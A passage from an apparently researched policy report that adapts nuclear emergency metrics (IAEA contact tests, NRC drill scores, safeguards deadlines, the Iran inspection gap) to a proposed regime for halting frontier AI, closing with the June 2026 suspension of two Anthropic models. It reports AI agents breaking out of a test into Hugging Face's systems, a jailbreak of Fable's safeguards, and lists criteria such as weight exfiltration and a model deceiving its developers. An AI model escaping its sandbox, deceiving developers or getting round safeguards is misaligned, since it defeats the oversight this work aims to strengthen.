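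### What a reply proves

A prompt reply shows that the IAEA has the right address, the channel works and someone is available to read the message. Wrong contact details can make an otherwise good plan fail. The US health department that had the wrong phone number for an airport would have found the mistake with one test call.

ConvEx-1 mainly tests whether contact points can receive messages, whereas the convention's central duty is to send them. An officer who confirms a test message from Vienna at 03:00 has not shown that the government would send Vienna a message at that hour if the news were bad and a minister wanted to wait. A working contact point in Moscow before Chernobyl might well have passed every test. The Soviet government chose to stay silent, and a test of communication links can't measure a government's willingness to use them.

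A contact test shows even less about whether a report would be true. The country where the accident happened supplies the information, and the convention requires only what that country has at the time. The best protection against a false report is a second source, and the IAEA has some that don't depend on that country responding. In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, some of them through earthquake alerts and the media. The same year, 51 countries regularly shared their radiation measurements through an IAEA system.

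With a response rate of 42%, the IAEA has no proof that the other 58% of contact points would receive a real warning, but the share that would miss one may be smaller. An officer may have read the message and not confirmed it because it was only a test, and in a real emergency the IAEA would presumably keep trying by other routes.

A contact point can also improve its score without becoming more useful. An automatic reply or a call centre whose staff know nothing about reactors would meet any time limit. The usual remedy is to ask for something only a competent person could supply, such as the name of the official who could authorise a warning at the time of the test.

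### A contact test for AI

The same method would suit an AI halt, because a halt order has to reach people before it can take effect. An authority could send an unannounced message to the duty officers of frontier developers (the companies and state projects that train the most capable models), cloud providers and governments. Cloud providers are included because they may have to carry out the halt. The authority could also test links between governments, such as the US-China channel for AI incidents.

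The message would state clearly that it is a test and that nobody should stop anything. It would ask for an acknowledgement from a person, then a second reply once the duty officer has reached someone with the authority to halt the organisation's AI systems, giving that person's name and role. The second reply matters because a lack of authority was the most common obstacle in Perez's incident data.

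The table gives invented results for a message sent at 03:10 on a Sunday, with limits of 15 minutes for acknowledging it and 60 minutes for reaching someone with authority.

| Organisation | Acknowledged after | Reached someone with authority after | Met both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 minutes | 22 minutes | Yes |
| Developer B | 6 minutes | 35 minutes | Yes |
| Cloud provider C | 3 minutes | 95 minutes | No |
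| Cloud provider D | No reply | No reply | No |
| Government E | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | Yes |

Four of the five organisations acknowledged the message on time, but only three met both limits. Cloud provider C was the fastest to acknowledge and the slowest to find anyone who could act, so a test that measured only acknowledgement would have ranked it first. Provider D counts as a failure, so the score is 60%. If the authority excluded provider D for lack of data, as the national 7-1-7 studies did with events that had no dates, the score would rise to 75%.

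For a halt that has to cover every developer at once, an average overstates readiness. If six developers each have a 90% chance of answering on time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all six do so is only 53% (0.9 to the sixth power). The authority should also report how often every developer answered on time and how long the last one took.

A monthly ten-minute test at 20 organisations would take only 40 hours of staff time a year in total. The main expense would be employing duty officers. Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people once holidays and illness are included. Large cloud providers already keep engineers on call for outages, so their extra cost would be small, but a government office that closes at five would have to hire more staff.

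The test would also not interrupt any computing, so companies could not object that it costs them revenue or puts a long training run at risk, as they might with drills that stop real workloads. This makes it possible to test often, which a reliable score requires. A desk that answers only 78% of messages would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through twelve monthly tests without a miss. With weekly tests, a desk would have to answer about 94% of messages to have the same chance of a perfect year. However, weekly messages might teach tired officers to confirm them without reading.

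Two security problems need to be solved first. Anyone who can imitate the authority's messages could send a false halt order, so recipients need a way to verify the sender, and the test should include that check. The IAEA's single figure shows why it is important to publish results by organisation, but doing so would also tell an attacker which companies don't answer and when, such as on Sunday nights. The authority could give an organisation a few weeks to fix a fault and then publish the result anyway.

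The contact test measures only one short interval at the start of a halt, so a perfect score would still leave most of the chain from emergence to verification untested. Hugging Face could not have used a tested list of phone numbers to find out whose agents had broken into its systems in July 2026. A reply also would not show whether the person with authority would agree to a halt, or how many hours the machines would take to stop. The initial contact is probably the only part of the mechanism that an authority could test next month with little more than a list of names.

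## The 15-minute emergency declaration at US nuclear plants

A government that staffs its contact point around the clock may still be slow to declare an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, sets a time limit for that decision at nuclear plants. Its Drill/Exercise Performance indicator is the percentage of emergency decisions and warnings, nearly all of them in drills, that a plant's staff get right within 15 minutes. It is the closest precedent for turning drill times into an official readiness score. Almost every plant now passes, so the score may no longer be much help in identifying which plants are ready.

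### Criteria and clocks

To declare an emergency quickly, staff need to know in advance what counts as one. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* defines as the specific events or symptoms that signal an emergency. One level might be a particular radiation reading, and another the loss of outside power for a set time. Each level belongs to one of four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. An unusual event poses no threat to the public, while a general emergency may require an evacuation. The plant's procedures specify a response for each class, so staff don't have to devise one during an accident. Plants adapt their lists from NEI 99-01, a template from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The NRC has endorsed the method.

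The scoring rules are in a second guideline, NEI 99-02. The two organisations produced it together, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. The current version, NEI (2013), allows 15 minutes for each of three actions.

| Action | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Signs that an action level has been reached are available to control room operators | Staff declare the class of emergency |
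| Notification | Staff have declared the class or decided on a recommendation | The plant reaches the first state or local agency |
| Recommendation to protect the public | The necessary data are available | Staff decide what to recommend, such as an evacuation |

Suppose a radiation monitor in the control room passes its limit at 02:00. The shift manager notices at 02:09 and declares an alert at 02:13, and a colleague notifies the county at 02:27. Classification took 13 minutes and notification 14, so both were on time, although the county heard 27 minutes after the monitor passed its limit. If the shift manager had not noticed until 02:16, the classification would have been late even with an immediate declaration.

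The best feature of this design is that the clock starts when the reading is available, so a plant can't gain time by being slow to notice it. This start time is also usually easier to establish than the first day of an outbreak, because instruments can record it. NEI calls the 15 minutes a goal and warns that it is not a grace period for trying to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

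The time limit for notification is more lenient. A plant that has to warn several agencies meets the limit when it reaches the first. Some states have agreed to a longer limit, such as one hour, and plants there score themselves against that instead. In a drill, a colleague can play the county official, so unanswered calls presumably don't delay the notification.

### Why speed is not enough

The NRC counts an action as a success only if it is both timely and accurate. Without the accuracy requirement, staff could declare a general emergency at every alarm, and the county might evacuate thousands of people unnecessarily. The time requirement discourages staff from waiting until they are certain.

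A classification is accurate if it matches the class that the plant's own criteria call for. For a notification to be accurate, staff must also fill in a form correctly, including the wind direction, whether radioactive material is escaping, and whether the event is a drill. One wrong entry can fail the whole notification, though evaluators may overlook a small error in wind speed that would not change the advice to the public. NEI (2018) objected that this treats plants unequally, because their forms differ and a plant can only fail on entries that its form includes.

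Declaring an emergency when no action level has been reached also counts as a failure. But staff earn no credit for correctly judging an event harmless, because the score counts only the declarations that a scenario calls for. The drills therefore test for missed emergencies more thoroughly than for false alarms. Real events can be harder to score because a crew may declare an emergency and later retract it. NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency Following a Retraction* (2019) proposed new guidance for scoring these cases.

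Another NRC indicator counts unplanned scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns. Some industry representatives warned that including manual scrams could make operators reluctant to shut down a reactor when they should, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. An AI regulator that counted every halt as a failure would give companies a similar reason to hesitate.

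### Calculating the score

An opportunity is any occasion when staff should classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protection for the public. A general emergency normally provides four: the classification, its notification, the recommendation and the notification of that. The score covers the previous eight quarters, or two years:

Score = 100 × (timely and accurate actions) ÷ (all opportunities)

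Plants must count real emergencies and the exercises the NRC evaluates. They can also count other drills identified beforehand, but they can't remove an opportunity because staff did badly. If the person running a drill prompts someone towards the right answer, that opportunity counts as a failure.

In the guideline's worked example, three good quarters do not bring a plant back to 90%. The plant starts with 40 successes in 48 opportunities, or 83.3%. In the next quarter its staff get 23 of 24 right, which raises the total to 63 of 72, or 87.5%. A quarter with 11 of 12 right raises the score to 88.1%. In the third quarter they get all 12 right while an old quarter with 11 of 12 drops out of the total, and the score reaches 89.3% (75 of 84).

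| Score | Colour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Green | The plant corrects its own problems, under routine inspection |
| 70% to just under 90% | White | The NRC increases its oversight of the corrections |
| Under 70% | Yellow | The NRC becomes involved in the corrections |

A white score can also move a reactor from the first to the second of the NRC's five overall categories, which brings a supplemental inspection. Unlike some other indicators, this one has no red band for unacceptable performance, because the NRC found no risk-based reason to link a particular drill score to a mandatory shutdown.

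The NRC used a crude method to set the 90% threshold. Its staff reviewed inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, estimated ten opportunities per exercise, and assumed success wherever inspectors had reported no problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They took the square root of the success rate, called the result, 9.7%, a standard deviation, subtracted it from the average to get about 87%, and rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this "may not be a mathematically rigorous use of the standard deviation".

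It is not a valid use at all, since the standard deviation of a success rate depends on the number of attempts. The NRC expects about 60 opportunities a year at a plant with one reactor (the drills it lists actually add up to 52). With 120 opportunities over two years and a 96.4% success rate, the standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points:

√(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.017

If failures are independent, an average plant will almost never score below 90% by chance. But failures probably cluster in bad drills, so scores will vary more. Even so, 90% is a lenient limit that only plants well below the 1990s average will fail to meet.

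The single percentage can also hide weak decisions. The NRC first planned separate scores for classifications, notifications and recommendations, but concluded that plants had too few opportunities for three scores. It also argued that all three depend on the same training and procedures. It estimated that 120 opportunities would include about 50 classifications, which are decisions about whether there is an emergency and how serious it is. A plant that got 12 of those wrong or late, nearly one in four, and did everything else perfectly would score 108 out of 120, or 90%, and still be rated green.

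A plant with a poor score can improve it by holding more drills. To get from 40 out of 48 to 90%, it would need 32 more successes in a row (72 out of 80), which is about four full-scale drills. Some people within the NRC worried that this would make the score less meaningful, and staff discussed limiting how many opportunities could count. They decided against it because the aim is for plant staff to be proficient, and extra drills are a good way to achieve that. This argument is persuasive if the added drills are as hard as the old ones. But plants choose in advance which opportunities to count, and the guideline lets them leave out a recommendation for people more than ten miles away because such decisions are improvised, even though they may be among the hardest in a severe accident.

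### Stopping plants from drilling only their best team

The drill score does not depend on who takes part. The NRC recognised that a plant could coach the same few people through several "dress rehearsals" and send them to an exercise every year. A second indicator therefore measures the share of key emergency staff, such as shift managers and the people who call the authorities, who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past two years. A plant is rated green at 80% or more and yellow below 60%.

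The two scores are linked because a plant that credits someone with taking part in a drill must also count that person's classifications, notifications and recommendations in the drill score. A plant with 50 people in key positions needs at least 40 of them to take part, and it can't leave out the results of the weaker ones.

The industry resisted this indicator because it measures activity rather than results and penalises plants with large emergency teams. Some NRC inspectors complained instead that the 80% threshold was too lenient to mean much. They have a point, because a person counts after one drill in two years and a fifth of the key staff need no recent practice. A plant could also give its best team most of the extra drills, as long as enough other people took part once. Publishing the worst team's score would prevent this, although each team might have too few opportunities to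 produce a reliable score.

### Nearly every plant passes

Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top overall category for 2025, up from 85 of 94 in 2024. The other five were rated lower because of equipment or maintenance failings, not drill scores, so presumably every plant scored at least 90% on its drills. The industry sees such results as real progress, and NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* claimed in 2020 that every NRC indicator had improved over 20 years.

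Two of the five reactors, both at Watts Bar in Tennessee, made the list because an inspection found that their operator had failed to maintain the public address system. Staff there might well declare an emergency on time and then struggle to warn the people on site, a problem the drill score did not reveal.

The NRC answers this kind of criticism by saying that indicators only sample performance and that inspections cover the rest. It also never meant the indicators to rank good plants. For its indicators in general, the NRC set the green threshold so that about 95% of plants would pass and inspectors could concentrate on the outliers. It therefore planned for a high pass rate, but the score still doesn't show whether a plant at 99% is better prepared than one at 93%.

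Some evidence suggests that the drill score could once identify weak plants. When the NRC tested it on data from 70 plants between 1994 and 1997, the low scorers were generally those whose emergency preparedness was already known to be getting worse. However, if the scores in that test also came from inspection reports, the test may mostly have compared inspectors' opinions with those same opinions. The NRC's technical basis does not compare drill scores with how plants handled real emergencies.

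Real emergencies count towards the score but barely affect it. If a plant with 118 successes in 120 opportunities failed to recognise a real emergency, its score would fall from 98.3% to 97.5%. The NRC also inspects the response to every actual event, which is a much better safeguard than the percentage.

NRC's *Plant Summaries* notes that plants calculate the indicators themselves and report them voluntarily. Inspections are therefore also the main check on whether plants report honestly. In 2025 the NRC rated itself red on completing its routine inspections. Aird (2026) attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover in 2026 (*Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*).

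The scoring system may soon change because the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules in July 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* says the emergency preparedness changes would "remove prescriptive language of lesser safety significance". Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that all plants could choose performance-based emergency preparedness rules and that the NRC expected to publish the final version of the revision in December.

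NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), an industry draft, would score plants under such rules by counting each plant's missed objectives over eight quarters. One miss or none would be green, and two or more would be yellow. A plant could no longer dilute its failures with extra drills, but each extra drill would be another chance to fail, so plants would have a reason to hold as few as possible.

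### Declaration criteria for AI

A regulator could time a decision about AI the same way if someone writes the criteria beforehand. Without them, evaluators can't establish when the clock should have started or whether the decision was right. The criteria below are invented examples.

| Possible criterion | Could a duty officer check it within 15 minutes? |
|---|---|
| An agent under test connects to a computer outside the test environment | Yes, if the company logs network connections |
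| Someone copies model weights to an unapproved location | Probably, if the company logs large transfers |
| A model appears to be deceiving its developers | Probably not, because experts may need days to investigate and could still disagree |

The first two would suit a 15-minute limit. For the third, the criterion could be a specific test result, or the duty officer could have 15 minutes to call in a review team instead of reaching a verdict. A graded scheme like the nuclear one would help, because an officer could declare the equivalent of an unusual event with little disruption and alert whoever has the power to order a halt. No list of criteria will cover every danger, so the scheme should also let the officer declare an emergency based on judgement, as nuclear emergency directors sometimes do.

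Under the rule about available signs, an AI company's score would depend heavily on what it logged. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. If its logs showed from the start that the agents had left the test, a clock like the NRC's would count those days as a failure. If no log showed it, the NRC's method would leave the event out of the score. A company could then improve its score by monitoring less, so a regulator would also have to specify what companies must log.

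AI drills should also include false alarms, and credit staff who correctly decide not to declare an emergency. A duty officer who has practised only on scenarios that warrant a declaration may learn to declare every time. Declaring a nuclear emergency does not in itself shut down the reactor, but an AI declaration might lead directly to a halt that cuts off millions of users.

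## IAEA detection deadlines for diverted nuclear material

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, check that countries do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. The NRC can expect most US nuclear plants to report their own drill scores honestly, but IAEA inspectors can't rely on honesty because the government they are inspecting may be hiding a diversion. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a cheating government would need to turn each material into a bomb. An AI inspectorate could similarly base its deadlines on how soon a developer could restart a halted training run.

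### From conversion time to inspection date

Safeguards agreements under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty call for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and the IAEA has quantified both terms. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is the time needed to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goal is the longest the IAEA should take to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

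For uranium, these numbers depend on the share of uranium-235 in it, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, highly enriched uranium at least 20%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
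| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Except for metal, each detection goal is close to the longest time it would take to convert the material for use in a bomb. Inspectors have three months to detect the diversion of spent fuel, because a government would first have to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive waste. They have a year for low-enriched uranium, because it would need further enrichment.

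These goals apply in full unless the IAEA has concluded that a country has no secret nuclear material or activities. They are still in use. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that the agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month.

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium as oxide, for a total of 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. Plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks to convert, so the goal is to detect diversion within one month, and inspectors have to check the store 12 times a year. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, four checks a year would be enough.

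Inspectors put seals on containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements instead of measuring everything again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

### The chance of meeting the deadline

An inspector who visits every month but looks into only one can will probably miss a theft. The IAEA therefore also sets a detection probability, the chance that its checks will reveal a diversion if there is one. Its basic formula for the number of items to check is:

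n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to get one significant quantity. In the plutonium store, N is 100 and D is 4, because four 2 kg cans hold 8 kg.

| Verification level | Chance of checking at least one emptied can | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 6 |
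| Medium | 50% | 16 |
| High | 90% | 44 |

These percentages assume that inspectors always recognise an emptied can. If their instruments recognised one only 80% of the time, the 90% would fall to about 83%. A thief could instead take 80 grams from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. Every can would then be 4% short, which only a precise measurement would show.

A one-month detection goal means little without a detection probability. At the low level, if each month's sample is independent, inspectors would need four visits to have a better than even chance of detecting the diversion, and eleven to reach 90%. Visiting every three months at the high level would be a better safeguard than visiting every month at the low level, although the monthly schedule appears stricter.

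Plants that process plutonium in bulk are harder to check than a store of cans, because some material always seems to be missing. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 1% for plants that separate plutonium. At a plant handling 5,000 kg a year, that is 50 kg, or about six significant quantities, so the books could look normal after the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Closing the books monthly would reduce the uncertainty to about 4 kg, if measurement errors did not carry over from month to month. Frequent checks therefore help inspectors notice smaller losses and notice them sooner.

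Inspectors also have to limit false alarms, because someone has to investigate each one. The glossary gives 1% as a typical chance that a statistical test indicates a loss when nothing is missing. At that rate, monthly tests at 50 plants would still produce about six false alarms a year.

### Deadlines that are too long

Several of the detection goals are longer than the conversion times they are supposed to be shorter than. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique of the system, quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The one-month goal for metal doesn't meet this standard. A government could remove the metal the day after an inspection and finish the weapon parts within ten days, about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

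The other goals have the same problem if a government works quickly. Low-enriched uranium can take as little as three months to convert, so an annual inspection could come nine months too late.

The definition of conversion time provides a partial defence of the deadlines. It assumes that the government already has every facility it needs, has tested the process, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. It also leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Most governments would take much longer, but those most likely to divert material are also the most likely to have made these preparations.

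Another defence is that safeguards are meant to deter diversion as well as detect it. A government may decide against diverting material if it expects inspectors to find out, even if they would find out too late to stop the first bomb. This is plausible, but the IAEA concedes that deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable", so nobody can use it to show that a month is short enough.

Detection is also only useful if it leaves time to respond. Breakout time is the time a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the outcome the agreement was meant to prevent. For a deadline to prevent that outcome, it has to satisfy:

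time between checks + time to confirm + time to respond ≤ breakout time

If breakout takes twelve months, confirming a suspicious result takes one month, and an effective response takes six months, inspectors have to visit at least every five months. If breakout takes ten days, even a camera that raised the alarm instantly would leave only ten days for a six-month response. The only remedies are to prepare a much faster response or to lengthen the breakout time, for example by limiting how much highly enriched uranium a country may keep.

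Unpredictable inspections help with the timing problem. If inspectors had a one in 30 chance of arriving on any given day, they would arrive during a ten-day conversion about 29% of the time, whereas a government that knew the dates of monthly visits could fit the conversion between them. But a purely random schedule would leave 36% of 30-day periods without a visit, so random inspection works better with a maximum interval between visits.

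The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it can carry out some without notice. At some fuel factories, operators send a record of their operations to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors check it at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows when anyone will check them. The arrangement also makes it harder for two factories to pass the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice.

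### Undeclared sites and tailored inspections

Inspecting a declared store of nuclear material more often does not reveal a secret one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran a large covert weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly near research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors could have met every deadline for Iraq's declared material and still missed the programme, just as a country can meet the 7-1-7 target for every outbreak it finds and still miss others.

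The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that it approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information and access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less.

The IAEA also began to plan inspections for each country as a whole. Its analysts map the routes by which a country could obtain enough material for a bomb. One route is to divert spent fuel, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal somewhere else. The analysts then set a target for each route, which can include a detection probability and a time period. Inspectors have a chance to detect the effort at each stage and can concentrate on the routes that matter most.

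Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judge that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective and efficient. One worry about tailored inspections is that the IAEA might treat similar countries differently. IAEA (2014) replied that it would use uniform procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement, and that measuring and accounting for nuclear material would remain central to its work. It added that the approach created no new rights or obligations. That may reassure governments worried about intrusive inspections, but it means inspectors gained no new power to enter a suspicious site.

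Tailoring can also mean fewer inspections. A country qualifies for reduced checks at some sites if the IAEA finds no sign of secret nuclear activity anywhere in the country, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 75 countries had this status. Reducing these checks is reasonable because a country with no secret plants would need longer to make a bomb. But if the IAEA wrongly concluded that a country had none, it would relax its checks on a country that could make a bomb sooner than it assumed.

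Judging the results has also become harder for outsiders. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained about changes made since 2010, saying that the IAEA still required minimum timeliness goals but no longer stated in its annual safeguards report whether inspectors had met them (FDD 2017). The NRC publishes drill scores for each plant, so the public can learn more about how quickly a US plant declares a practice emergency than about how promptly the IAEA checks plutonium.

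### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows what happens when inspectors cannot carry out any of their checks. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) and later news reports describe the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has breached its safeguards agreement |
| June 13, 2025 | Israel begins attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA stops its inspections |
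| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| November 20, 2025 | Iran terminates the Cairo agreement |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again, and the IAEA again stops its inspections |
| September 9, 2026 | The board reports Iran to the UN Security Council |
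| November 13, 2026 | The IAEA reports that it still has no access to the bombed sites |

When the first attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Iran could technically use this uranium in a bomb, but according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the country would more likely enrich it to weapons grade first.

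The stock was uranium hexafluoride, a gas compound. According to the IAEA's table, a pure compound of highly enriched uranium takes one to three weeks to convert, so inspectors should check it every month. By November 13, 2026, they had carried out none of the 17 monthly checks that had fallen due. The IAEA could not establish how much of the uranium was left or where it was.

This case should be recorded as a time-to-verify of more than 17 months and still increasing. If the IAEA left out checks that it could not complete, as the national 7-1-7 studies left out events without dates, its record would omit Iran's most dangerous material. A missed check is not evidence of diversion, though. The uranium may still be in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it, or under rubble elsewhere.

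Satellite images have helped only a little. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack and did not grant access. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried.

The longer the gap lasts, the harder the eventual inspection will be. The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge, so it can't resume verification just by checking its seals. If inspectors return and find only 300 kg, they will have to work out whether the rest was destroyed, buried or taken.

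Iran's breakout time is also uncertain. The IAEA has had no access to the country's workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021, and doesn't know how many Iran has. It also doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing began first. A deadline based on breakout time depends on accurate information about what the other side could do.

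The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the delay. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it faces military threats. In a September 2026 statement (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason still kept inspectors out. Iran has allowed some inspections of its undamaged power plant at Bushehr, so access is possible at least there. But its security concerns are hard to dismiss, because the United States, one of the four governments demanding access, bombed the country in both 2025 and 2026.

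The board reported Iran to the Security Council 454 days after finding it in breach. That delay is longer than any deadline for detection and every conversion time in the IAEA's table, including the twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The four governments described the report to the Council as mandatory and said the board had postponed it to give Iran more time. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions.

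Governments might act faster if inspectors caught a diversion in progress, since the board's finding mainly concerned old activities at undeclared sites. But the referral had not restored access by November 19, when *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four governments were accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Military action came one day after the board's finding and ended the inspections that could have shown where the uranium was.

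## The June 2026 order to take two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, about a day after a warning about them. By comparison, the IAEA's board took more than a year to report Iran to the Security Council. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a developer to suspend general access to a model. Several of the times in the June 2026 case are recorded to the minute.

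Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

### From a warning to an order

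Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and at least five other companies had called them by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

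Amazon can't have known about the jailbreak for much more than two days, because Fable had launched only that Tuesday. But the warning depended on what came up in a phone call, so it could easily have taken longer.

The order followed quickly partly because of the legal tool the government chose. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that these letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping these steps saves time but excludes people who might have spotted a mistake or suggested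 a narrower order.

### When the clock started

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but provided no details of the threat. By this account, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the written directive arrived.

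Herrera and Nolan also place the 90 minutes before the directive. In *The Wrong Lever*, the blogger adakonig treats the 90 minutes as part of the Commerce order, which would end the limit at 6:51 p.m. instead. The earlier time is more likely, because Anthropic describes the written order as effective immediately.

Officials date the start of the dispute earlier, and one told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had received no previous communication of a national security threat. These accounts could both be true if officials discussed the jailbreak that morning without calling it a national security threat. A written order is therefore a better milestone than a phone call, because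 both sides can check when it was received.

### How long the models took to go offline

The table sets out the public record for June 12, with the 1 p.m. call as the company source described it.

| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the call | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | 0 | |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive | 4 h 21 min | 0 |
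| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page lists both models as suspended | 7 h 50 min | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 8 h 26 min | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable still answers an outside user | 8 h 57 min | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | The same user's next request fails | 8 h 59 min | 4 h 38 min |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive, and news reports roughly agree. The last two rows come from Willison (2026), a blogger who ran a script that sent Fable a one-word greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to reach the model.

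Willison's log shows why a developer's announcement is weak evidence of a halt. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) reproduces the status entry headed "We've suspended access" and gives its time as 12:50 a.m. on June 13. IsDown (2026) lists the same entry in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so Anthropic posted it at 8:50 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. At 9:01 p.m. Willison could still use Fable in Anthropic's app and its coding tool, and the API answered him for almost another hour. A halt time taken from the status page would therefore be 69 minutes too early.

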